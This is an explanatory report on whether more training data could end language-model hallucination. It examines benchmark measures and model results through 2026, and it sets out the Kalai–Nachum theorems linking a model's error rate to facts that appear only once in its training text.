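# Can more training data eliminate language model hallucinations?

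## What would it mean for more training data to end hallucination?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They answer most everyday questions correctly, but occasionally they confidently state something specific and plausible that is false, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

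Some people hope that a model trained on enough text would stop hallucinating. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how training works, how one counts errors, and what "stop" means.

The word "hallucination" also has wider uses. *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes output that conflicts with established facts from output that conflicts with the user's text or with something the model wrote earlier. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) draws a similar line between errors of factuality and errors of faithfulness. The hope for more data concerns facts about the world. A larger stock of facts would not obviously prevent a model from garbling a document in a summary, or from making a reasoning error such as miscounting the letters in a word.

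### How a model acquires its facts

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text cut into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. "DEEPSEEK", for instance, may become D, EEP, SEE and K. At every point in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues write of trillions of tokens. Elon Musk put the size of Grok 4, a 2025 model from his company xAI, at 3 trillion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models.

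A model's parameters hold the fact that Lima is the capital of Peru as a strong tendency to continue certain sentences with "Lima", not as anything like an encyclopaedia entry. Training also doesn't mark any sentence as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, points out that pretraining supplies only examples of fluent language, with none labelled as invalid.

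This stage produces a base model. Base models tend to be calibrated, which means their probabilities match how often they are right. If a calibrated model gives each of many claims a 70% probability, about 70% of those claims are true. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster whose predicted chances of rain match the share of days on which it rains. But a model can be calibrated without having the information needed to answer correctly. A model with no information about someone's birthday could give each of 365 days the same probability and be perfectly calibrated, yet if it had to name a day, it would be wrong 364 times out of 365.

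Developers then post-train the base model using methods such as reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely and other answers less likely. This stage turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. It also affects whether the assistant gives its best guess when it cannot answer a question or abstains with a response such as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues credit post-training with reducing some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But they also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning was less so.

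### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

When a question has a single right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain. OpenAI illustrates these three outcomes with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row of the table can be calculated from the three rows above it.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
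| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of all answers that were not correct | 33% | 99% |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the error rate is the share it answers incorrectly. The o4-mini model answered nearly every question, while the other model declined about half. Accuracy was two points higher for o4-mini, but its error rate was almost three times the other model's.

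The last row is a measure that *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced for a test of 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics. All four researchers work at Artificial Analysis, which calls the measure "hallucination rate". OpenAI uses the same phrase for the plain error rate, so this report calls the Artificial Analysis measure the "AA hallucination rate". It is how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give the right one. The test also allows for partly correct answers. In the paper's example, which asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton, 24.8 is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. The full formula is wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. Artificial Analysis kept that formula in the current edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026).

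These measures can disagree sharply. In the November 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and an AA hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of only 16% but an AA hallucination rate of 26%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. A model that got 95 of 100 questions right and the other five wrong would have an AA hallucination rate of 100%, the worst possible figure, because it never abstained. In the October 2026 edition, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, while a different model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest AA hallucination rate, at 4%. A claim that hallucination has fallen, or that more data made it fall, therefore means little unless readers know which of these measures changed.

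### Where false answers come from

Sometimes a model hallucinates because it never learned the fact. Duke University Libraries (2026), in a short explanation for students, contrast the capital of Peru, which the training text mentions often and consistently, with topics on which the text is sparse or contradictory. Kalai's doctoral dissertation is an example of a sparse topic. When asked for its title, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different one, with the years 2002, 2005 and 2007, but the correct year was 2001. All three titles sound like computer science dissertations because titles of that kind are common in the training text, even though this particular title is not.

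In other cases, a model repeats a false statement because it learned it from its training text. This is called an imitated falsehood. Duke University Libraries give the example of the claim that the Apollo moon landing was a hoax. If the claim appears often enough in the text, a model may repeat it confidently, even if people have thoroughly debunked it elsewhere.

A model can also be unsure and guess. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found signals in a model's internal activity of how likely its answer is to be correct. So a model may have usable evidence that it is unsure and still state an answer without qualification. OpenAI's two models seem to show how much difference guessing can make. Their accuracy was almost the same, which suggests (lucky guesses aside) that they had similar knowledge of the subject, yet their error rates were 49 percentage points apart.

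More data could most plausibly fix hallucinations caused by ignorance. A model can learn a missing fact if the added text states it often enough, but it can't learn facts that nobody has written down or events later than the training text. When a model repeats falsehoods from its training text, the effect of more data depends on what the added text says. Accurate text might outweigh the error, but more text from the same web pages could repeat it. More data would help least with guessing, because guessing concerns how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer. A larger corpus would leave the model unsure about fewer questions, but would not by itself change how it handles the rest.

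These sources overlap in practice. DeepSeek-V3 did not know Kalai's birthday but gave a date anyway. Developers could fix this error by teaching the model the date or by teaching it to say that it does not know. Alansari and Luqman trace the causes of hallucination through six stages of a model's development, from collecting and preparing data to generating answers. Collecting more text directly affects the first stage.

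### What "eliminate" could mean

In the strictest sense, eliminating hallucination means that the model never gives a false answer. This is easy to achieve if the model doesn't have to be useful. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, which responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but few people would want it as an assistant. The harder goal is a general assistant that answers freely on any subject and is never wrong. OpenAI holds that accuracy can never reach 100%, whatever the size of the model, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could determine. If so, even a model with all existing knowledge would sometimes have to abstain to meet the strict standard.

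On a more practical reading, ending hallucination means making the error rate too small to matter. How small that is depends on the use. One wrong answer in a thousand would be acceptable in a pub quiz but alarming in a hospital pharmacy. Kalai and colleagues face the same difficulty when they discuss penalties for wrong answers, because the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies with the application and its users. On this reading, a model can reach the goal without being perfect, and steady improvement counts as progress towards it.

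Ending hallucination could also mean that a model still gives some false answers, but never without a warning of doubt. This reading fits the definition of hallucination most closely, since a wrong date offered as a guess is an error but not a confident one. The warnings would have to be calibrated, with strong doubt where the model is usually wrong and little where it is usually right. Otherwise a model could meet the requirement by attaching the same disclaimer to every answer, and users couldn't tell which answers to doubt. OpenAI relies on something close to this reading when it says hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain. People who expect language models always to make some mistakes may therefore not disagree with those who think hallucination is avoidable.

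### The hope in scale and the arguments against it

The everyday hope that more training data will end hallucination rests on the belief that too little data causes it. TechRadar's *What are AI Hallucinations?* quotes a commentator, Curtis, who lists insufficient training data and inadequate model evaluation as the top causes.

A stronger argument for scale is that large models seldom make mistakes about facts that their training text mentions frequently, such as Einstein's birthday, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. More text would mention more facts that often, and more parameters would give the model room to store them. OpenAI notes that mistakes in spelling and in matching parentheses already disappear as models grow. Factual knowledge seems to improve with scale too. When Grok 4 took first place for accuracy on the November 2025 test, Artificial Analysis suggested that its number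 of parameters and the amount of computation spent on pretraining might explain the result. Kalai and colleagues, whose theory is the one most often cited against the hope that scale will end hallucination, grant that a base model would make no errors if it exactly matched the distribution of error-free training text. A model that answered every question correctly would also never hallucinate, though OpenAI presents this argument in order to dispute the premise that a model could do so. Defenders of scale also don't need to claim that it would remove every error, only that the remaining errors would become too rare to matter.

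The first objection is cost. Kalai and colleagues add that the perfectly matched model "would require prohibitively large training data". The facts that a model still gets wrong are mostly in the long tail, the many facts that each appear only rarely in any body of text. To teach them by brute force, a developer would have to find or write text that covers them and then pay for the computation to train on it. The objection is that any budget would run out before all these facts were covered.

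Others doubt the accuracy of the training text. Zhang and colleagues observe that developers gather pretraining text automatically from the web, that it often contains a good deal of fabricated, outdated or biased information, and that its size makes such material difficult to remove. Duke University Libraries describe training data that mixes Reddit threads and conspiracy videos with academic sources. Kalai and colleagues list the problem as "garbage in, garbage out", though their central theorem is that a base model can be expected to make errors even when its training text contains none. If no large corpus can be guaranteed free of falsehoods, a bigger one gives the model more falsehoods to imitate as well as more facts to learn.

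The remaining argument is about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues have done the most to make it prominent. A typical test awards a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none, so developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess. In a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, like the paper he co-wrote, Vempala argues that post-training makes the problem worse when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Jackson and colleagues accept the diagnosis, and their own test deducts a point for each wrong answer. If the argument is right, a model trained on a much larger corpus would have fewer gaps in its knowledge but would still fill the rest with confident guesses.

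## Have newer models, trained on more data, hallucinated less?

On hard factual questions, the best models of late 2026 give fewer wrong answers and more right ones than the best models of late 2025, but the two changes are only loosely connected. Errors fell most when models began to abstain where earlier ones would have guessed, and in one case they fell by more than a third while accuracy stayed flat. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from additional training text, because the leading laboratories do not disclose how much text they use.

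### How AA-Omniscience works

The fullest public record comes from AA-Omniscience, the Artificial Analysis test that introduced the AA hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues designed it to measure what a model can recall without help. The first edition's 6,000 questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. These domains account for 44% of US wages.

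An agent built on a language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of a particular document. For example, it drafted a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Because many cases have, it narrowed the question to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a draft question about the exact date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

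The models answer from memory, without documents or web search. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident, and told that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. A separate language model grades each answer. When the researchers ran the test ten times on a sample of models, the scores barely changed, so chance has little effect on the rankings.

Besides accuracy and the AA hallucination rate, Jackson and colleagues report an index. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention or a partly correct answer counts as zero. They scale the total to run from −100 to 100. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Two formulas connect the measures:

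- error rate = (1 − accuracy) × AA hallucination rate
- index = accuracy − error rate, in percentage points

For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20 on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in April 2026. It therefore answered 37% of all questions wrongly (57 minus 20). Those wrong answers were 86% of the 43% of questions it didn't answer correctly, so its AA hallucination rate was 86%.

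The researchers acknowledge that a program abstaining from every question would score zero on the index, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models in November 2025. Only three models scored above zero, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored just 4.8.

These error rates are much higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation, because the researchers wanted questions that only an expert could answer and tested each one on models from several laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. This screening may also make later models look slightly better by comparison. If the researchers favoured questions that the models of 2025 got wrong, those models would score worse than their general knowledge would suggest, while a later model with different gaps would not be affected in the same way.

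### Results from November 2025 to late 2026

The table covers about a year of results for leading models. Jackson and colleagues published the scores for the first three models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came soon afterwards, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an index of 13 and accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. Most of the later first-edition scores come from Jackson and colleagues' updates to the leaderboard in the spring and September of 2026.

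Artificial Analysis (2026) reported AA hallucination rates for OpenAI's two most recent models at maximum reasoning effort, the setting at which a model works longest on each question. The rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Astra's accuracy was four points higher. At the settings just below maximum, Astra's index was 43 or 44, which implies an accuracy of about 62%. The last two rows use the current edition, v1.1, in which Gemini 4 Carbon has an index of 54 and an AA hallucination rate of 11%. The missing values are calculated from the two formulas and could be off by a point or two because of rounding. A tilde marks the rougher estimates.

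| Model | Edition and date | Accuracy | AA hallucination rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1, Nov 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Grok 4 | v1, Nov 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | v1, Nov 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | v1, Nov 2025 | ~53% | ~85% | ~40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | v1, spring 2026 | 55% | 49% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | v1, Apr 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | v1, mid-2026 | ~58% | 92% | ~39% |
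| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1, Sept 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | v1, Sept 2026 | ~62% | 51% | ~19% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1, autumn 2026 | 68% | 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1, autumn 2026 | ~59% | 11% | ~5% |

The highest accuracy on the first edition rose from 39% to 67% in ten months. Later training cut-offs explain little of this gain, because fewer than 2% of the questions concern information that first became public in 2025. The newer models mostly got better at recalling information that was already public when developers trained the older ones.

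Error rates changed less consistently. GPT-5.5 was 21 percentage points more accurate than Claude 4.1 Opus, but it also gave more wrong answers (37% against 31%). GPT-5.6 Sol had the same error rate as Grok 4 the year before, about 39%, although its accuracy was about 19 points higher. It attempted almost every question, abstaining far less often than Grok 4.

OpenAI's newer models have made fewer errors through both greater accuracy and less guessing. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the error rate fell from 49% to 37%. All of that reduction came from an 18-point rise in accuracy, as the AA hallucination rate went up slightly. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, accuracy rose by only about four points, but the error rate fell by about 20. If Astra had still answered wrongly on 92% of the questions it could not get right, as Sol did, its error rate would have been about 35%. So roughly four of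 the 20 points came from greater accuracy and the other 16 from less guessing.

Google's models are a sharper example. On the leaderboard in the spring of 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 56%. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 55% of questions and wrong on 22%. Gemini 3 Pro must have been wrong on at least 36%, because its index was at most 20 points, the score that took third place in April. If the two models knew roughly the same facts, then most of the answers the newer one stopped giving were bad guesses, since it gave up about one correct answer for every 14 wrong answers it avoided.

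A user choosing between the leading models in late 2026 faces the same trade-off. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it gives a wrong answer more than four times as often. Gemini 4 Argon is even more cautious. Its AA hallucination rate is 4%, so it can be wrong on at most about 4% of all questions. But its index was lower than those of the top three models, and since so few errors were lowering it, the model must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

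Some of the smaller differences in the table may come from changes in the test. Artificial Analysis replaced the grading model in January 2026 and again in August, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 53% in November 2025 and 56% the following April, so a three-point gap between models tested at different times means little. Artificial Analysis (2026) described the effect of the August change as small, with most models moving by less than a point on its broader Intelligence Index, which includes AA-Omniscience.

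The move to v1.1 was a larger change. Artificial Analysis cut the set to 3,000 questions, removing those that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones, and it warns against comparing scores across editions. Claude Fable 5.1 has nearly the same figures on both, but most models score lower on v1.1. Gemini 4 Carbon's low error rate is therefore best compared with Fable 5.1's on the same edition. The gap there is 17 points, which is far too wide for a change of grader to explain.

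### Larger models know more but do not always guess less

Developers usually train larger models on more text, so comparing models by size is an indirect way to look for an effect of data. Jackson and colleagues could compare sizes only for open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and found that larger ones tended to be more accurate. In November 2025, the most accurate open-weight models were Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and a version of DeepSeek R1, both very large.

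Scores on the index did not follow model size in the same way. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, beat the larger and newer Kimi K2 models because its AA hallucination rate was only 51%. General ability did not reliably predict index scores either. Jackson and colleagues note that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on a combined measure of reasoning, coding and other skills but poorly on the index, because they guessed so often.

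The lowest AA hallucination rate on the leaderboard in September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters and is very small by current standards. Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy, had a rate of 73%. A model as small as MiniCPM5-1B can hold only a small fraction of the facts that an expert-level test covers. It answered at most 1% of all questions incorrectly, so it must have abstained on nearly all the questions it couldn't answer. A developer can evidently train a model to decline questions without first giving it much knowledge.

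This doesn't mean that being larger makes models guess more. MiniCPM5-1B is an extreme case, and many small models guess often. Two models of the same size can guess at very different rates if their developers post-trained them differently.

### The reversal at OpenAI in 2025

In a well-known case before AA-Omniscience, newer models hallucinated more than an older one. In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its own tests of a new model. One of the tests was PersonQA, which covers publicly known facts about people. OpenAI's earlier model o1 had an accuracy of 47% and what the company called a hallucination rate of 16%. The figures were 59% and 33% for o3, and 36% and 48% for o4-mini.

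The two figures for each model suggest that o3 gave more correct answers than o1 but also twice as many wrong ones, because it answered nearly every question. Many people took this as a sign that hallucination was getting worse as models advanced. If both figures are shares of all questions, as they are in OpenAI's SimpleQA results, o1 abstained on about 37% of the questions and o3 on only about 8%. Of the questions they did not answer correctly, o1 gave a wrong answer to about 30% and o3 to about 80%. OpenAI similarly said that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more true claims and more false ones.

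The smaller model knew less than o1, which OpenAI said it expected of a small model, and it also abstained less often.

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with PersonQA hallucination rates of 49% and 53%, according to their model card. OpenAI again cited the limited knowledge of small models as a reason. But in the SimpleQA figures given earlier, gpt-5-thinking-mini, released the same month, made about a third as many errors as o4-mini with almost the same accuracy. Error rates across OpenAI's models therefore rose and fell by large amounts within a year, while the models' knowledge changed much less.

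### Why this record cannot isolate the effect of data

Measuring how additional text affects hallucination would require comparing two models that differ only in the amount of text they were trained on. No such pair of commercial models is on record. OpenAI described the training data for GPT-5.5 only in general terms, as a mixture of public web text, licensed material, and data from users and human trainers, so outsiders cannot tell how much more text, if any, it was trained on than GPT-5.

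Between one model and the next, developers may also add parameters, filter the text more carefully, or give the model longer to reason before it answers. They also revise post-training, which can change both how often a model guesses and how well it retrieves what it has learned. Any of these changes could explain an increase in accuracy. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because a cautious model will sometimes withhold an answer that would have been right.

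The two formulas help narrow down the cause, because extra training text should mainly affect accuracy. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, errors fell by at least 14 points while accuracy stayed the same. A change in post-training is a much more likely cause than extra text, though Google's results alone can't prove it.

Open model families allow a cleaner comparison because some developers publish the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 (2024) on more than 15 trillion. In the Llama 3 model card, Meta compares base models from both generations, which removes most of the influence of post-training. One test used the TriviaQA trivia questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia.

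| Base model | Training tokens | Correct on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 72.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | over 15 trillion | 78.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 trillion | 79.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | 87.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | over 15 trillion | 89.7% |

The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters. At 70 billion parameters, training on more than seven times as much text reduced the share of questions without a correct answer from 12.5% to 10.3%. For the smallest models, the share fell from 27.9% to 21.5%, though the newer model was also slightly larger. In both cases, the share fell by about a fifth. Llama 2 13B did slightly better than Llama 3 8B with less than a seventh of the text, so extra parameters could make up for having much less data.

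Even in this comparison, the gains may not all come from the larger quantity of data, because Meta also changed the mixture of sources, the filtering, and the way it cut text into tokens. Trivia with answers in Wikipedia is also easier than the questions in AA-Omniscience. Most of it concerns facts that many web pages repeat, which are easier for a model to get right than facts that appear only once or twice in the training text.

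## Why do rare facts go wrong even when the training text contains no errors?

Even if a developer removed every falsehood from a training corpus, a base model trained on it would still invent facts. Pretraining teaches a model to produce text that resembles the corpus, and much ordinary text consists of specific details about obscure people and events. A model that has learned how obituaries are written will include dates in them, even for people whose dates were not in the corpus.

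Kalai, Nachum and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), the journal version of their preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They prove that, for facts with no pattern, a base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data. The proof starts from the task of telling valid statements from errors, which is simpler than answering questions.

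### Recognising errors and producing them

In a hypothetical exam, the only task is to judge whether each of a set of plausible statements is valid. Half of the statements come from the training text, which the researchers assume contains no errors. The other half are errors picked at random, with every possible error equally likely. For example, the preprint gives "There are 2 D's in LADDER" as a valid statement and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" as an error.

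One can use any language model to answer such an exam, because the model assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above a threshold, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1 divided by the number of possible errors.

Their Theorem 1 relates how often the model produces an error when it generates text (the error rate) to the share of exam statements that the rule marks wrongly (the misclassification rate).

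- error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

To see where the 2 comes from, suppose there are a million possible errors. Together they make up half of the exam, in equal shares, so each is one two-millionth of it. The rule accepts an error as valid only if the model generates it with a probability of more than one in a million. An accepted error is therefore at least twice as common in the model's output as in the exam.

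The rule can also reject true statements. Suppose the rejected ones make up 20% of the training text, and so 10% of the exam. A calibrated model gives statements below the threshold the same total probability as the training text does, so they also make up about 20% of its output. Very little of that 20% can be true, because there are few true statements and the model generates each one below the threshold with a probability of at most one in a million. False statements therefore make up nearly 20% of the output, which is again about twice the share of the exam that the rule wrongly rejects.

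The last two terms of the formula, the ratio of valid statements to errors and miscalibration, cover the approximations in this argument. The ratio is small whenever a fact has many plausible but false alternatives. Miscalibration is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining tends to remove this difference. If a model put too much total probability on statements above the threshold, training could easily improve its predictions of the training text by scaling all those probabilities down by the same factor.

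Kalai and colleagues argue in the preprint that errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language at all, although a particular architecture can add errors of its own. People sometimes blame hallucination on next-word prediction, since a model may begin a sentence that it cannot truthfully finish, but the proof does not depend on the model's architecture or on whether it produces text one token at a time.

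### The birthday example

Theorem 2 extends the result to models that answer questions. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the correct date and "I don't know". The threshold is therefore 1/364, and the ratio of valid answers to errors is 2/364, or about half a percent.

Suppose the training text always gives a date and, as in the earlier example, a calibrated model has no information about someone's birthday. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the rule marks every date as an error. This is wrong only for the true date, but true dates make up half of the exam, so the misclassification rate is 50%. By the theorem, the model's error rate must then be at least 99.5%. The actual rate is 99.7% (364 in 365).

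Suppose the text mentions 100 people equally often, and the model has learned the birthdays of 80 of them but nothing about the other 20. The rule misclassifies 10% of the exam. The theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 19.5%, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. If the training text always gives a date, all of the model's output lies above the threshold and none of the training text does. The model's miscalibration is therefore 100%, which makes the lower bound on its error rate negative.

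Calibration therefore has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Most people would call a model well calibrated if it said "I don't know" exactly when it didn't know. By the theorem's measure, that model would be miscalibrated, because it would give dates less often than its training text, whose writers usually knew them.

### Estimating how much the text leaves out

The model in the second example failed on 20 people because it had learned nothing about them. To apply the theorem to a real corpus, we need to know how much of the subject the corpus leaves out. We can estimate this from the corpus alone, using a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953.

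Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person. The Good–Turing estimate gives a 20% chance that the next mention from the same source will be about someone new. This is because, if we remove one mention at random, there is a 200 in 1,000 chance that the other 999 don't include the same person. *Forking* (2026), a paper on how models overfit repeated text, gives the exact identity that the expected share of one-off items in a sample of n + 1 equals the expected probability of something new after n draws.

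The missing mass is the probability that a new example will contain a fact that never appeared in the training data. It can be estimated by the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Proofs in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* bound the difference between the two. With a million training examples, the singleton rate is within about 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass with 99% probability, whatever the distribution of the facts.

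### From missing facts to a minimum error rate

Theorem 3 applies to what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a list of possible answers and independently of every other question, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help work out the next person's. The researchers also assume that each answer can be written in only one way and that the training text contains no wrong answers, although it may include some abstentions.

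If a person's birthday never appears in the text, training cannot depend on it. One can therefore imagine that chance picks the date only after training has ended. Whatever probabilities the model has settled on by then, the classification rule will on average be right only half the time in the part of the exam about people like this. The misclassification rate is thus at least about half the missing mass. Doubling it, as in Theorem 2, gives the missing mass itself, which the singleton rate estimates. With N training examples, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

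- error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − miscalibration

Kalai and colleagues consider a corpus in which 20% of birthday facts appear once. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, so the base model must be wrong at least 18.9% of the time. With only a million examples, the term containing N alone subtracts about 12 points, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is much lower.

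The researchers also prove that the bound is close to the best possible by constructing a calibrated model whose error rate is only slightly above it. The model memorises every answer in the training text. When it has seen no answer to a question, it abstains at the rate found in the text and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the billion-example case, its error rate is at most 20.0%.

The constructed model correctly handles every singleton, meaning a fact that appears only once in the text. Its errors are on facts the text doesn't contain, and the number of singletons indicates how many of those there are. A real model may also fail to retain a fact it saw once, which would add errors beyond the minimum.

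The percentages are also easy to misread because they are based on mentions rather than people. A celebrity whose birthday appears 10,000 times counts 10,000 times in both the singleton rate and the error rate. The theorem assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They expect more errors when the assumption fails, but someone who asks only about famous people should see fewer.

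Two of the four researchers, Kalai and Vempala, had already proved an earlier form of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), where they called the singleton rate the "monofact" rate. They considered models that generate text without a question to answer, and they left out abstentions. One of their examples is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. If half of all posts of this kind contain a fact that appears nowhere else, about half of the posts that a calibrated model generates in the same style will be false.

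Their proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that false alternatives far outnumber facts, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the rest. They also show that the bound holds separately for each type of fact, so the same model can have a high minimum error rate for lunches and none for national capitals, because any large corpus repeats the capitals many times.

### Why examples of "I don't know" are not enough

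Adding abstentions to the training text does not by itself teach a base model to abstain on the questions it can't answer. Theorem 3 already covers this case, because it allows the text to contain abstentions on any question at any frequency. The model learns how often writers abstain, and they do so when they don't know the answer themselves, regardless of whether the model can answer correctly.

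Suppose the training text contains questions about obscure people's birthdays, with a date given for 70% of them and "I don't know" for the other 30%, chosen at random. When asked about people who don't appear in that text, a calibrated model will also answer "I don't know" 30% of the time. It will give a date the other 70% of the time, and almost all of those dates will be wrong.

Adding abstentions to the training text lowers the minimum error rate, but only because the model then answers less often. If 1,000 abstentions are added to the corpus of 1,000 birthday mentions with 200 singletons, the singleton rate falls from 20% to 10%, since abstentions count toward the total but not as singletons. The minimum error rate falls with it. Half of the model's responses are now abstentions, but at least about 20% of the dates it does give are still wrong. To lower that share, the model would have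 to abstain on the particular questions it cannot answer, and predicting the training text doesn't teach it to do so.

### How quickly more data shrinks the bound

Adding text lowers the singleton rate, but how quickly depends on how unevenly the text mentions facts. The following calculation illustrates this with an assumed distribution, not data from a real corpus. The i-th most mentioned fact appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i^s, where s is greater than 1. When s is large, a few well-known facts get most of the mentions, and the share going to rarely mentioned facts grows as s approaches 1.

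In a corpus of N mentions, the expected number of mentions of the fact at rank i is proportional to N/i^s. This number falls to about one at a rank proportional to N^(1/s). Most facts ranked well before that point have appeared in the corpus, while most ranked well after it have not. The total probability of all facts beyond rank R is proportional to R^(1 − s). Substituting N^(1/s) for R gives a missing mass proportional to N^(1/s − 1), and the singleton rate falls at the same pace.

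| s | Singleton rate falls as | Reduction from doubling the data | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | N^(−1/2) | 29% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | N^(−1/3) | 21% | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.1 | N^(−1/11) | 6% | about 2,000 times | 100 billion times |

*Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives the same exponent, in different notation, for a learner that only memorises what it sees. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), researchers studying how people learn debugging, assembly and repair work had found the formula independently.

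The unevenness matters more than the number of facts. If a million facts were equally likely to appear in the text, a million mentions would leave about 37% of them unseen, and ten million would leave only 0.005%. If the list of facts is finite, the unseen share eventually falls rapidly under an uneven distribution too, once the corpus is large enough to include the rarest facts. The calculation assumes that new text comes from the same distribution as the old, so a developer who deliberately sought out text about rare facts could do better than the table shows.

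As a rough comparison, the Llama base models missed about a fifth fewer trivia questions with over seven times as much training text. If every miss came from a fact absent from the training data, s would be between 1.1 and 1.15, near the slow end of the table. But a model can also miss a question whose answer was in its training data.

A slow curve of this shape doesn't prove that missing facts are the cause. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) finds the same exponent in networks that classify sequences by learning their underlying structure, where memorisation does not explain it.

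### An experimental test

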